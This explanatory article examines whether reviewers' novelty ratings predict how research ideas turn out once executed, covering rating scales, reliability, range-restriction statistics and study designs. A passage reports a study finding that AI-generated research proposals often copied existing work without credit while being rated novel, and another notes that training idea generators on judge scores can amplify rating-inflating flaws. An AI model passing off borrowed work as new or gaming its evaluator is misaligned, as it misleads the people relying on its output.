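# Do reviewer ratings of novelty predict which research ideas succeed when executed?

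## What a novelty rating is and what it would have to predict

A novelty rating is the score a reviewer gives a research idea for how different it is from existing work. Research funders receive many more ideas than they can afford to carry out, and most choose among them by asking experts to score written proposals, partly on novelty, before anyone has done the work. It is a separate, empirical question whether ideas rated highly for novelty do better than others once someone has built them and run the experiments.

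Funders can sometimes support only a small share of the proposals they receive. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research across the EU, received 7,710 proposals from early-career researchers for its 2027 Starting Grants and expects to fund about one in 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026) puts the number of awards at 373, down from 421 in the previous round. Each award is worth about 1.5 million euros over five years.

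AI has made research ideas much easier to produce. A large language model (LLM), such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to follow instructions. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) had an LLM write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. When *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested AI-written and human-written ideas, a researcher took about 103 hours on average to carry out a single idea. At that rate, carrying out a shortlist of a hundred would take about 10,300 hours, or around five years of full-time work for one person.

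The system that wrote the 4,000 ideas is a simple research agent, meaning an AI system that proposes, implements or runs experiments with little human help. This one only proposes them. It looks up papers on a topic, gives some of them to the LLM and asks for ideas, then removes near-duplicates and expands the rest into full proposals. It ranks the proposals with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks ideas or papers in place of a human reviewer. The judge compares two proposals at a time and picks the better one. In each of five rounds, the system pairs proposals that have a similar number of wins, and a proposal's score is its total number of wins.

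Other LLM judges give a number directly. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Yusuf, 2026) had six models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils and compared their scores with those of the human reviewers. In one British call for cybersecurity research, AI rejected half the applications before any person had seen them (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026). After a backlash, the organisers promised to look at every application again (Times Higher Education, *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed*, 2026).

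### A ten-point scale

A rating from 1 to 10 means little unless reviewers have a similar idea of what a 6 is, so review forms usually describe some of the points in words. These descriptions are called anchors. Si and colleagues wrote two sets of anchors for novelty, a short one for reviewers who saw only a proposal and a longer one for reviewers of the finished paper.

| Score | Anchor for a proposal | Anchor for a finished paper |
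|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many existing ideas are the same | Essentially identical to many existing papers, with no new insight |
| 3 | Very similar ideas exist | Minor variation; several papers present nearly the same concept |
| 5 | Some differences, too few for a new paper | Incremental differences, too little originality for a paper of its own |
| 6 | Notable differences, probably enough for a new paper | Notable differences, likely enough for a new paper, though it builds heavily on existing ideas |
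| 8 | Major differences from all existing ideas | Major differences from all known work, and insights that significantly advance the topic |
| 10 | Very different from everything existing, in an interesting and clever way | Highly original; groundbreaking, clever or unexpected, and also impactful |

The points in between have no description. Reviewers also had to justify each score in two or three sentences, and to name the similar work if they scored an idea low. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for reviews written by AI, notes that a reviewer needs a specific earlier paper to show that an idea is old, but can support a claim that it is new with a search that finds no close match. Such a search can miss earlier work because the reviewer used the wrong keywords.

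To choose between a 5 and a 6, a reviewer has to judge whether the idea is different enough to justify a paper. Towards the bottom of the right-hand column, the anchors cover the idea's value as well as its difference, so a novelty score can include an opinion about value. An 8 requires an advance and a 10 requires impact, so a reviewer who follows the wording exactly can't give a 10 to a very unusual idea that leads nowhere.

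A novelty rating also depends on the cutoff date for earlier work. Reviewers of the proposals compared them with work that had appeared online before July 2024, while reviewers of the finished papers could count work published before December 2024. An idea can lose novelty during execution if another group publishes it first.

Scores from different review forms are not directly comparable. On the ten-point scale in *Agentic-Ideation* (2026), an incremental idea, such as a standard application of known methods to a new domain, scores 6, and a non-obvious combination that offers substantial insight scores 7 or 8. Schopf and Färber's *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) uses a five-point scale that places new combinations of known approaches at 3. To reach 4, an idea must have some aspect that existing work lacks. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, use a scale that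 runs the other way, from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), according to Edge for Scholars' *Evaluating Applications Under NIH’s Simplified Review Framework for Research Project Grants* (2025).

Researchers define novelty in several ways. Schopf and Färber collect definitions under which an idea is novel if it introduces a previously unknown element, combines known elements in a way nobody has tried, or applies them in a new context. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), a test for systems that generate ideas, scores the novelty of the problem, method, scenario and insight separately. These scores would distinguish an old method applied to a new problem from a new method applied to an old one, which a single novelty score might not.

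Writers also use related terms inconsistently. Many use "originality" as a synonym for novelty. "Innovation" often means more, since an innovation must also have an impact in practice, according to *SC4ANM* (2025). NIH reviewers, however, use the word for something close to plain novelty. Software computes bibliometric novelty from a paper's references or text, without a reviewer's judgment. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) covers these measures.

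### The other scores on the form

Reviewers of proposals usually score several qualities besides novelty. Feasibility is whether someone can carry out the idea with the time and resources available. Si and colleagues defined that person as a typical computer science PhD student with one to two months, ample access to commercial language models and limited computing hardware. Expected effectiveness is how likely the idea is to work, for instance by beating its baselines, the established methods for the same problem. Excitement is how influential the project would be if completed. The overall score is a single judgment of merit. Si and colleagues tied it to conference standards, so a 6 means marginally above the acceptance bar at a major AI conference.

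Soundness is whether the methods are technically correct and the experiments test what they are meant to test. Si and colleagues scored it only on finished papers. A reviewer of a proposal can spot flaws in the plan but cannot check experiments that have not been run.

An ordinary idea can have one of these qualities without the others. *ReviewMap* (2026) notes in its instructions for assessing papers that the first solution to a problem may matter little, while a large-scale validation of a known technique may matter a great deal. NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* likewise allows that a project with no novel concepts may be critically important to its field. A method can also be original but impossible to run, like the example in *AlphaIdeaBench* that needs the label it is supposed to predict as an input.

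Feasibility is also different from worth. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine two proposals on AI-driven news systems. One is about a language with few speakers, for which there is no dataset or agreed measure of success. The other is about a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible. Trattner and LaRosa argue that if panels keep choosing on that basis, the language with few speakers will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before.

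Some review forms combine criteria that others rate separately. In *Agentic-Ideation*, feasibility covers technical soundness and the likelihood of success. In *DeepInstructor* (2026), a system for evaluating ideas, it covers ease of execution and effectiveness. *DeepInstructor* also tells an LLM to score novelty high if a written evaluation of the idea is positive and low if it is negative, so general praise can raise the novelty score unless the evaluation deals only with novelty. *HARPA* (2025), a framework for generating ideas, borrows much of its questionnaire from Si and colleagues but adds a hint that an idea someone has already tried should generally not be rated very exciting. This hint may partly explain any positive correlation between its novelty and excitement ratings.

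An overall score can hide which part of an idea failed. For this reason, *AlphaIdeaBench* reports its twelve scores separately, four for novelty and eight for validity and feasibility, as well as their unweighted average.

### What counts as success

Executing an idea means building it, running the experiments and reporting the results. Success is harder to define because it depends on which result one measures.

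The obvious test of a proposed method is whether it beats its baselines. Si and colleagues give a finished method a 3 for effectiveness if it is mostly on par with its baselines, a 5 if results are mixed and an 8 if improvements are strong and consistent. This is close to what people mean when they say that an idea worked. But the result depends on the choice of baselines, since weak ones are easy to beat, and it doesn't show whether anybody needed the improvement or understands its cause. The test also doesn't suit some kinds of research, such as theory. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, tells its reviewers not to penalise theory papers for lacking experiments.

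A benchmark score is a narrower measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way, which makes it easy to compare projects that use it without relying on anyone's opinion. The score leaves out anything the tasks do not cover, including cost (unless the marking counts it) and whether the method works elsewhere.

Blind reviewers, who do not know whose idea they are reading, can rate the finished work instead. They can judge soundness, significance and the quality of the analysis, which a benchmark score does not measure. But their ratings are still opinions, formed soon after the work is done, and may reward novelty directly. If reviewers like novelty in both proposals and finished papers, the early novelty rating would predict the later overall score even if the novel methods worked no better than the rest.

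Publication has the same problem, since NeurIPS reviewers assess originality along with quality, clarity and significance. It is also a yes-or-no outcome that depends on the venue, and a project its authors never wrote up looks the same as one that every journal rejected.

Citations come later and show that other researchers noticed the work. They leave out use outside the literature, they favour crowded fields, and some are criticisms. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated ideas, defines impact as the potential for fundamental breakthroughs or long-term progress, and explicitly as more than short-term citations. Similarly, NIH reviewers give an overall impact score for how likely a project is to exert a "sustained, powerful influence" on its field, which nobody can observe for years.

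Most of these measures count an idea that does not work as a failure. Sometimes that is wrong, because researchers could learn more from an idea that loses to every baseline than from a small improvement. NeurIPS has a separate category for negative results, but a disappointing experiment is not enough to qualify. The paper has to explain the failure, change how researchers approach an important question, and contradict something they believed. Si and colleagues had every proposal include a fallback plan in case the method failed, such as turning the project into an analysis of why.

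NeurIPS also has a category for highly novel ideas that are too broad for a single paper to validate. It may be too early to judge these ideas a success or failure after one execution.

### Three separate questions

The reliability of novelty ratings is how closely reviewers agree when they score the same idea independently. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong. For example, five reviewers may all give an idea an 8 because they all missed the same earlier paper. Even if they are right that the idea is new, it may still fail when executed.

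If proposals with better overall scores lead to better projects, a funder has some reason to trust its panel. But this wouldn't show whether novelty ratings predict success, because the overall score also reflects feasibility, expected effectiveness and whatever else the reviewers had in mind, and any of these could explain the result.

An overall score can predict results even when the novelty score does not. Suppose four proposals have novelty and feasibility scores of 8 and 2, 2 and 8, 8 and 8, and 2 and 2, and each overall score is the average of the pair. If only the two projects with high feasibility scores succeed, the successes have an average overall score of 6.5 and the failures 3.5, but average novelty is 5 in both groups.

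Answering the last question requires a separate novelty score that reviewers gave before the work began and a later measure of something other than novelty, because an idea can still look new after it has failed. Funders do not always collect a separate novelty score. Reviewers scored innovation separately for NIH applications due before 25 January 2025. For most research project grants since then, they have given a single score for the importance of the research, which combines significance and innovation, so follow-up studies of these newer grants will have no separate novelty score to test.

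## How to test whether a rating predicts results

Researchers usually measure how closely projects' early novelty ratings track their later results with a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the projects all fall on a rising straight line on a graph of results against ratings, and at 0 there is no straight-line relationship. The values in between are easiest to interpret in standard deviations (SDs), which measure how far scores typically lie from their average. If r is 0.4, projects rated one SD above the mean have results that average 0.4 SD above the mean.

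A correlation can miss a curved relationship. If moderately novel ideas did best and the least and most novel ideas did badly, the correlation could be close to 0 even though the rating was informative.

The correlation also depends on which projects are included. *Pilot Selection Methods*, a review of how air forces and airlines choose trainees, defines a test's predictive validity as how well it would separate the performance of selected and rejected applicants if the organisation had accepted all of them. The equivalent for research ideas is the correlation between ratings and results across all proposals, including those that nobody carried out.

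### Why an observed correlation can be too low

One reason is that reviewers disagree. Expressed as a number from 0 to 1, reliability is the correlation one would expect between two independent sets of ratings. Random error in the rating or in the measure of results weakens the correlation between them:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the result)

The true r is the correlation between error-free versions of the rating and the result. Suppose it is 0.57, the rating has a reliability of 0.5 and the result has no measurement error. The observed correlation among all applicants is then 0.57 × √0.5, or about 0.40. If the result is a reviewer's opinion, also with a reliability of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.285.

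A funder should care about the correlation of 0.40, because it has to choose using the ratings it gets. By averaging many reviewers' ratings, it could approach a correlation of 0.57. If one reviewer's ratings have reliability R, the average of k reviewers' ratings has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R). Using three reviewers instead of one would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.75 and the correlation from 0.40 to 0.49. This assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, since averaging doesn't remove errors they share.

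Range restriction weakens the correlation further. If every funded proposal scored an 8 or a 9, the ratings hardly differ, and small differences in rating can explain only a little of the difference in results. When a funder selects on the rating itself, the correlation among funded projects, r′, is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation among all applicants and u is the SD of the ratings among funded projects divided by their SD among all applicants. For bell-shaped ratings, funding only the top fifth makes u about 0.47. The correlation of 0.40 then shrinks to about 0.20. If the funder supports one proposal in 20, u is about 0.37 and the correlation is 0.16.

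A wartime test of American pilot trainees showed a larger drop. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) cites it as a precedent for applying range restriction to NIH grants. Scores on the screening test correlated 0.64 with completing pilot school, but only 0.18 among the 13% of men with the best scores. The range restriction formula gives about 0.34 for a cut that severe. Chance may explain part of the gap, because the top 13% was only about 135 men. The formula also doesn't fit a pass-or-fail outcome well.

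Funders rarely select on one score alone, and selecting on a combination of scores can make those scores negatively correlated among the selected proposals and weaken a score's correlation with results. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school that admitted the top fifth on the sum of a test score and school grades. Test scores and grades were unrelated among applicants but correlated −0.71 among those admitted, because anyone with a poor test score needed excellent grades to get in. The test's correlation with later success fell from 0.57 among applicants to 0.37 among those admitted.

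The same effect could make novelty look harmful. Suppose a panel adds novelty and feasibility scores, which are uncorrelated among applicants, and funds the top fifth. If feasibility correlates 0.4 with results and novelty is unrelated to them, novelty will correlate about −0.21 with results among the funded projects, because the more novel funded projects are, on average, less feasible. Something like this happened with the pilots. *Correction for Range Restriction* (Carretta and Ree, 2021) reports that one test correlated negatively with success among the men who would have met the usual standards, but positively among all the trainees.

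Researchers can estimate the correlation among all applicants by reversing the range restriction formula, using 1/u in place of u. Carretta and Ree advise correcting for range restriction first and unreliability second if selection was on the observed score. In the example, the first correction raises the correlation from 0.20 to 0.40, and the second raises it to 0.57. The reliability estimate should also come from the full range of applicants. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* warns that a restricted sample can make reliability look too low, and that correcting with that low figure can overstate validity.

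The correction assumes that the relationship is a straight line over the whole range of ratings and that results scatter equally widely at every rating. A researcher who has only seen projects rated 8 or 9 can't check either assumption for projects rated 3. Carretta and Ree describe a study of 147,288 US Navy test scores in which the corrected correlations were always closer to the truth than the uncorrected ones, though they were less accurate when selection was very tight. But *An empirical study of the accuracy of corrections for restriction in range* found no improvement when the true correlation was between 0.10 and 0.25, and the correlation for novelty ratings is quite possibly in that range.

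Researchers also disagree about how much correction is appropriate. *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of research on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school, argues that corrections that raise a correlation from 0.25 to 0.50 make the test look more useful for decisions than it is. *Validity of constructed‐response situational judgement tests in health professions education*, a meta-analysis of another kind of admissions test, reports that some experts favour raising such correlations by 0% to 30% and others by 30% to over 70%. It therefore seems best to report both the raw and the corrected figure, as Carretta and Ree recommend.

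Small samples are a different kind of problem. They don't push the correlation in a particular direction, but they can easily hide a real one. The usual 95% confidence interval uses Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

The interval for z is z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of projects. Each end converts back to a correlation through r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1). Correcting the interval for range restriction means correcting both ends. The table applies this correction to an observed correlation of 0.20 when a funder has supported the top fifth.

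| Funded projects followed up | 95% interval among them | Interval corrected to all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.08 to 0.45 | −0.17 to 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.00 to 0.38 | 0.01 to 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.29 to 0.50 |

Data from 50 projects can't distinguish a useless rating from one that predicts better than almost any selection test in use. The correction removes bias from the estimate if its assumptions hold, but it adds no information.

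Range restriction also means that studies need more projects. To have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation of 0.40 at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need results from about 47 projects drawn from all applicants. Among funded projects, where the same rating has a correlation of only 0.20, the researcher would need about 194. Failing to find a significant correlation in a few dozen funded projects is therefore weak evidence that the rating doesn't predict results.

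### What can make it too high

A good rating brings a project money, which helps it succeed. Suppose reviewers' ratings have no predictive value, but the top fifth of applicants get grants and a grant improves a project's result by half a standard deviation. The ratings will then correlate about 0.14 with results across all applicants. Lindner and Nakamura found that the NIH cut budgets more for projects with worse scores, so differences in support can have the same effect among funded projects. Acceptance at a conference also gives a paper an audience, which may bring it more citations.

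Rating novelty after the results are known can also inflate the correlation between novelty scores and success. Reviewers of a finished paper have already read its results, and a large improvement may make the method seem more original. Bias can also run in the other direction if the people who judge a finished project know how well its proposal scored.

The choice of projects can also inflate a correlation. To save money, a researcher might carry out only the best-rated and worst-rated ideas. This increases the spread of the ratings, so the formula for r′ applies with u greater than 1. Using only the top and bottom fifths would raise a correlation of 0.40 to about 0.54. This design is a reasonable way to test whether any relationship exists, but the higher correlation would exaggerate how useful the rating is for ordinary proposals.

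Finally, comparing five review scores with four measures of success gives 20 correlations. Even if all the true correlations are zero, about one of the 20 should be statistically significant at the 5% level. *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947), the US Army Air Forces' report on its tests for pilots, warns about a version of this problem, in which the few best predictors picked from a large set can do well in the original sample but have no value in the next one. A researcher testing novelty should therefore name the score and the outcome in advance.

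### What a given correlation is worth

A correlation of 0.1 or 0.4 is hard to interpret without a decision to apply it to. Suppose a laboratory has N ideas and will carry out only the one with the highest rating. Measured in SDs above the average idea, its expected result is

expected gain = r × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

A standard normal draw is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and an SD of 1. The largest of 10 such numbers averages about 1.54, the largest of 100 about 2.51 and the largest of 1,000 about 3.24. These averages are the expected ratings of the top-rated idea in pools of those sizes. Multiplying the idea's rating by r gives its expected result.

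| Correlation | Best-rated of 10 | Best-rated of 100 | Best-rated of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

A gain of 0.25 SD puts the result at about the 60th percentile of all the ideas, and a gain of 1.0 SD puts it at about the 84th. Even a weak rating is better than choosing at random, if it costs little. But with a correlation of 0.1, increasing the number of ideas from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.07 SD to the gain. A laboratory that can generate ideas almost for free would therefore gain much more by judging them better than by generating more of them.

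The right correlation to use here is the one between the actual ratings and results among all candidates, which was 0.40 in the earlier example. The 0.20 from funded projects would understate how useful the rating is, while the 0.57 would overstate it by treating the rating as more reliable than it is. A funder that supports many projects can use a similar calculation. The top fifth of applicants have an average rating 1.40 SDs above the mean, so with a correlation of 0.40, their results should average 0.56 SDs above the mean.

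The formula assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, that the straight-line relationship between ratings and results holds up to the highest ratings, and that the ideas are independent. It also assumes that the correlation comes from the same kind of ideas as those being considered. An AI system that writes thousands of ideas on one topic will produce many near-duplicates, so the effective N is smaller than the number of ideas.

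The assumption that results rise in a straight line with ratings is the one most likely to fail when someone searches through very many ideas for the highest rating. For example, one idea in 100 might have a flaw that reviewers can't see, which raises its rating by 4 SDs and guarantees a result 2 SDs below average. If the correlation between ratings and results is 0.40 among the other ideas, including the flawed ones lowers it to about 0.29, so the rating would still look useful in a validation study. Picking the top-rated of ten ideas would usually be fine, because probably none would be flawed. Among 1,000 ideas, about ten would be flawed, and one of those would almost certainly have the highest rating. The formula would predict a gain of about 0.9 SD from picking it, but its result would be 2 SDs below average.

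Training an idea generator to score well is even riskier. If the flaw raises scores, training will make it more common, and a correlation measured on the old ideas will no longer hold for the new ones.

### Four study designs

Most studies follow up funded projects, because records of them already exist. For example, *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) had data on 2,063 applications but could compare scores with citations only for the 227 that were funded. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* defends this design, arguing that better scores should still go with more citations among funded projects, and that projects funded despite a low score help by widening the range of scores.

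Proposals funded despite low scores widen the range of scores that can be studied, but they are not typical of low-scoring proposals. Someone at the funder usually saw merit in them that the score didn't capture. If that person was right, these projects will do better than their scores would predict, and the rating will look less predictive than it is.

A second option is to follow rejected applicants too. This can work for fellowships, because a rejected scientist often carries on with a career that researchers can track. It is much harder for projects that can't happen without the grant. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge's decision leaves a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns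 whether that person would have come to court. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, when only some patients get the test that would settle their diagnosis.

Some rejected projects go ahead with other funding, but these are probably the better ones, and they are often revised first. Statistical methods can fill in the missing results if the recorded information explains why they are missing. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a study of learner drivers in which even those who failed the theory test took the practical one. The researchers hid some learners' results and found that one such method recovered the true correlation between the two tests well. These methods are harder to apply to research panels, because much of what sways a panel never appears in its scores.

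A funder could avoid this problem by choosing some of its projects by lottery from the whole range of scores, so that the low-rated projects it supports are typical of low-rated proposals. Proposals can have different chances of selection, as long as the funder knows those chances and the analysis weights each project accordingly. Lindner and Nakamura consider random selection across the full range necessary for a valid test, and add that the projects must go ahead without improvements prompted by the reviews. A lottery among only the proposals near the cutoff is easier to defend to taxpayers, but it covers only a narrow range of ratings.

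The most informative design is to carry out every idea, whatever its rating. The Army Air Forces came close to this in 1943, DuBois reports, when it began recruiting men for pilot training regardless of how they did on the qualifying exam, which about 42% of them failed. The Army left their aptitude scores off their service records so that instructors couldn't be influenced by them. Because the sample included men who would normally have been rejected, the researchers could calculate each test's validity with and without them. Validity was generally lower among the men who had passed the exam, and it dropped most for the tests that correlated most strongly with the exam.

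The study was expensive and still incomplete. Of 1,311 recruits, 159 never entered pilot training, and only about a fifth of the whole group qualified as pilots. Research ideas also take a long time to test. Si and colleagues recorded 103 hours per idea, so carrying out 47 ideas would take about 4,800 hours. A study of that size would have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40, but detecting a correlation of 0.20 would take 194 ideas and about 20,000 hours.

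The study's organizers also have to assign researchers to ideas at random, or the most skilled people may choose the ideas that look best. Even then, the result of a single attempt depends on the skill and luck of the person who carried it out as well as on the quality of the idea. This makes the result a less reliable measure of the idea and lowers the observed correlation between ratings and results. Having two people carry out each idea independently would show how large this effect is, at twice the cost.

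## What reviewers respond to when they score novelty

A reviewer scores an idea's novelty by reading a description of it, recalling or searching for earlier work, and deciding whether the idea is different enough from the closest match. Reviewers can make mistakes at each step, and their general opinion of the idea can also affect the score. Two ideas can therefore get the same score for different reasons, only some of which are related to how the projects will turn out.

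### How authors describe their work

Reviewers first learn from a paper's authors what is supposed to be new about it. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers on Academic Paper Novelty*, compared the introductions of 15,328 *Nature Communications* papers with their reviews. They used an LLM to find sentences in which authors promoted their contribution, and rules and a trained classifier to find 38,561 sentences in which reviewers commented on novelty. They then checked whether each sentence was about new theory, methods or results.

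Authors and reviewers both wrote mostly about results, but reviewers focused more on methods than authors did. About 87% of the papers promoted new results, 38% new theory and 30% new methods. If each type counts once per paper, methods made up about 19% of the authors' claims, compared with 28% of the reviewers' comments. Only 49% of the papers that promoted new results received a positive comment from any reviewer on the novelty of those results. Reviewers openly disputed such a claim in under 1% of cases, but the journal had accepted all of these papers, so disputes are probably more common among submissions in general.

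Promoting a paper more heavily seems to make little difference to how reviewers judge its novelty. Yang and Zhang calculated each paper's bibliometric novelty from how unusual the combinations of journals in its reference list were, and split the papers into thirds. In the most novel third, reviewers commented more favorably on novelty when more of the introduction promoted the paper's contribution, but the statistical model explained only about 1% of the variation in their comments. The other two thirds showed no significant relationship, so Yang and Zhang's conclusion that heavy promotion backfires for less novel work goes beyond their evidence. Among moderately novel papers, reviewers disagreed more about novelty when the introduction used more promotional words.

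The study used published introductions, which authors may have changed after reading the reviews. But Yang and Zhang compared 50 papers with their preprints and found the parts about novelty largely unchanged in over 80% of cases. Wording could matter more for short proposals, because a reviewer has no results to check the author's claims against.

### What earlier work reviewers know

Reviewers often know about relevant work that a submission doesn't cite. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, searched the reviews of 8,294 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. They looked for reviewers who disputed a paper's novelty by naming earlier work, and could identify the earlier paper in 563 cases. The submission had not cited that paper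 in 353 of these cases (63%).

Other papers often looked more similar to the submission than the earlier paper the reviewer had named. For 197 of the cases, Liu and Zhai had a collection of papers on the same topic that included the named paper. When they ranked the collection by text similarity to the submission, the named paper's median rank was eighth. A reviewer who checked only the first few search results could easily have missed it.

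These reviews can't show how often reviewers fail to recognize an old idea. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) investigated this in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*. They asked 13 experts to assume that each of 50 AI-written research documents had copied existing work, and to try to find the source. Experts often spent over an hour on one document. Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals from Si and colleagues' research agent, and 14 were examples from earlier projects. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers who weren't told to look for copying had rated the agent's ideas as more novel than human ones.

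The experts scored each document from 1, completely novel, to 5, a direct copy whose method matched an existing one step by step. A 4 meant that the document borrowed significantly from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the source papers to check the experts' claims of copying or heavy borrowing. Those researchers confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the 50 documents. Including unconfirmed claims raises the total to 18, or 36%. The documents did not credit their sources. The experts rated only two of the 50 as completely novel.

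The paper's peer reviewers raised several objections. Telling experts to presume copying may have led them to see it where it was doubtful. The source authors could have shared that bias, since they were responding to an accusation that someone had copied them. Only one expert judged each of the 36 new proposals, and each expert chose which three of five proposals to review. About 40 of the 50 documents came from a single research agent. The 50 also include ten that the first author had checked in exploratory work, six of which initially scored 4 or higher. If all six are among the 18 suspected cases, the rate in the other 40 documents was 30%. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the confirmed rate is wide, from about 14% to 37%.

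The most serious problem is that the experts never examined human-written proposals under the same instructions. To address this, Gupta and Pruthi used an LLM to search existing reviews of 990 human-written papers for complaints of equally serious overlap, and found them for between 0.8% and 6.3% of papers, depending on the conference. But those reviewers had not been told to look for copying. If ordinary reviewers miss a lot of it, as Gupta and Pruthi argue, these figures are too low. The study is therefore good evidence that AI-written ideas can pass as novel when they are not, but weak evidence that they do so more often than human ideas.

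### Similarity to the reviewer's own work

Scientists rate ideas that resemble their own research as less novel. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,749 scientists with recent preprints. Each scientist received five hypotheses that LLMs had written about the question in the scientist's own paper, and rated them from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. The LLMs saw the question and its background, but not the scientist's hypotheses. After removing careless or otherwise unusable responses, the researchers had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science.

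Bao and colleagues measured how similar each AI hypothesis was to the author's own, on a scale where 1 means identical. An increase of 0.1 in similarity went with ratings about 0.3 points lower for novelty, about 0.3 points higher for probability and about 0.2 points higher for feasibility. Authors were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for all three ratings.

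A reviewer who gives a familiar hypothesis a lower novelty rating may be right, because they have already published something like it. But another hypothesis could be just as close to a paper the reviewer has never read, and they would have no reason to mark it down. The same idea can therefore get a high or low novelty score depending on who reviews it.

The scientists cared more about whether a hypothesis was likely to be true than whether it was new. Each extra point for probability went with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to pursue the hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. The scientists were choosing work for themselves, though, and might weigh these qualities differently when judging someone else's proposal. They also knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings. Scientists with more citations were less willing to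 pursue the hypotheses but didn't rate them as less novel, so their reluctance doesn't seem to have affected the novelty scores.

### How well experts agree

Reviewers who know different papers and have different standards will often disagree. Researchers commonly measure agreement on categories with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

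In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025), two experts sorted 51 ideas, most of them AI-generated, into novel, moderately novel and not novel. They had a list of relevant papers for each idea but could also use their own knowledge. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Some disagreements arose because the listed papers were not enough and the experts relied on their own knowledge of the field. Others were about where to draw the line between novel and moderately novel.

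Shahid and colleagues then made the task easier for a second round of 51 ideas, 17 of them from the first round. The experts labeled each idea novel or not novel, using only the papers provided. An idea counted as novel if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differed from that of every listed paper, or if it combined these elements in a unique way or applied them in a new domain.

With the stricter definition, kappa rose only to 0.68. The experts agreed on 43 of the 51 ideas, and in four of the eight disagreements, one of them had overlooked a detail in a paper. With so few ideas, the 95% interval for kappa runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, which is too wide to show that the stricter definition helped. Both experts also co-wrote the study, and reviewers who have never worked together would probably agree less. Giving the experts the same papers also removed one of the main reasons reviewers disagree,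 which is that they find different earlier work.

Reviewers at real conferences agree much less, at least about which papers are better overall. Bao and colleagues took pairs of papers submitted to the same conference and checked whether separate reviewers preferred the same one. Across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, the reviewers agreed 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, this implies a reliability of about 0.34 for a single reviewer, or about 0.61 for the average of three. Novelty scores may be more or less reliable than overall preferences, but 0.34 is probably a more realistic starting point for a single reviewer than the agreement between two co-authors.

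### General approval

Novelty scores also overlap with reviewers' opinions of the work as a whole. The ICLR review forms for 2022 and 2023 had separate scores for technical and empirical novelty, and Liu and Zhai considered using them to test software that measures novelty. For each score, they took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers closely agreed (an SD of at most 0.5 between reviewers' scores) and compared the scores with the conference's decisions.

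| Score | Novelty rating | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical novelty | High | 88 | 12 |
| Technical novelty | Low | 1 | 99 |
| Empirical novelty | High | 95 | 5 |
| Empirical novelty | Low | 1 | 99 |

A paper's high or low novelty score was enough to identify the decision in 93.5% of cases for technical novelty and 97.0% for empirical novelty. This may be because reviewers reject papers that aren't novel, or because they give low novelty scores to papers they already want to reject. Researchers with newer ideas may also do better experiments. The form is partly responsible, since reviewers gave a single score for "technical novelty and significance" and another for "empirical novelty and significance".

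Separating these explanations would require many papers that were novel but poor, or good but familiar. The technical sample has only 13 papers whose novelty rating and decision didn't match, and the empirical sample has six. Even these are hard to interpret, because a conference can reject a good paper.

The overlap is probably weaker among ordinary submissions, which include papers with middling or disputed novelty scores. Liu and Zhai chose papers with extreme scores and left out those on which reviewers disagreed.

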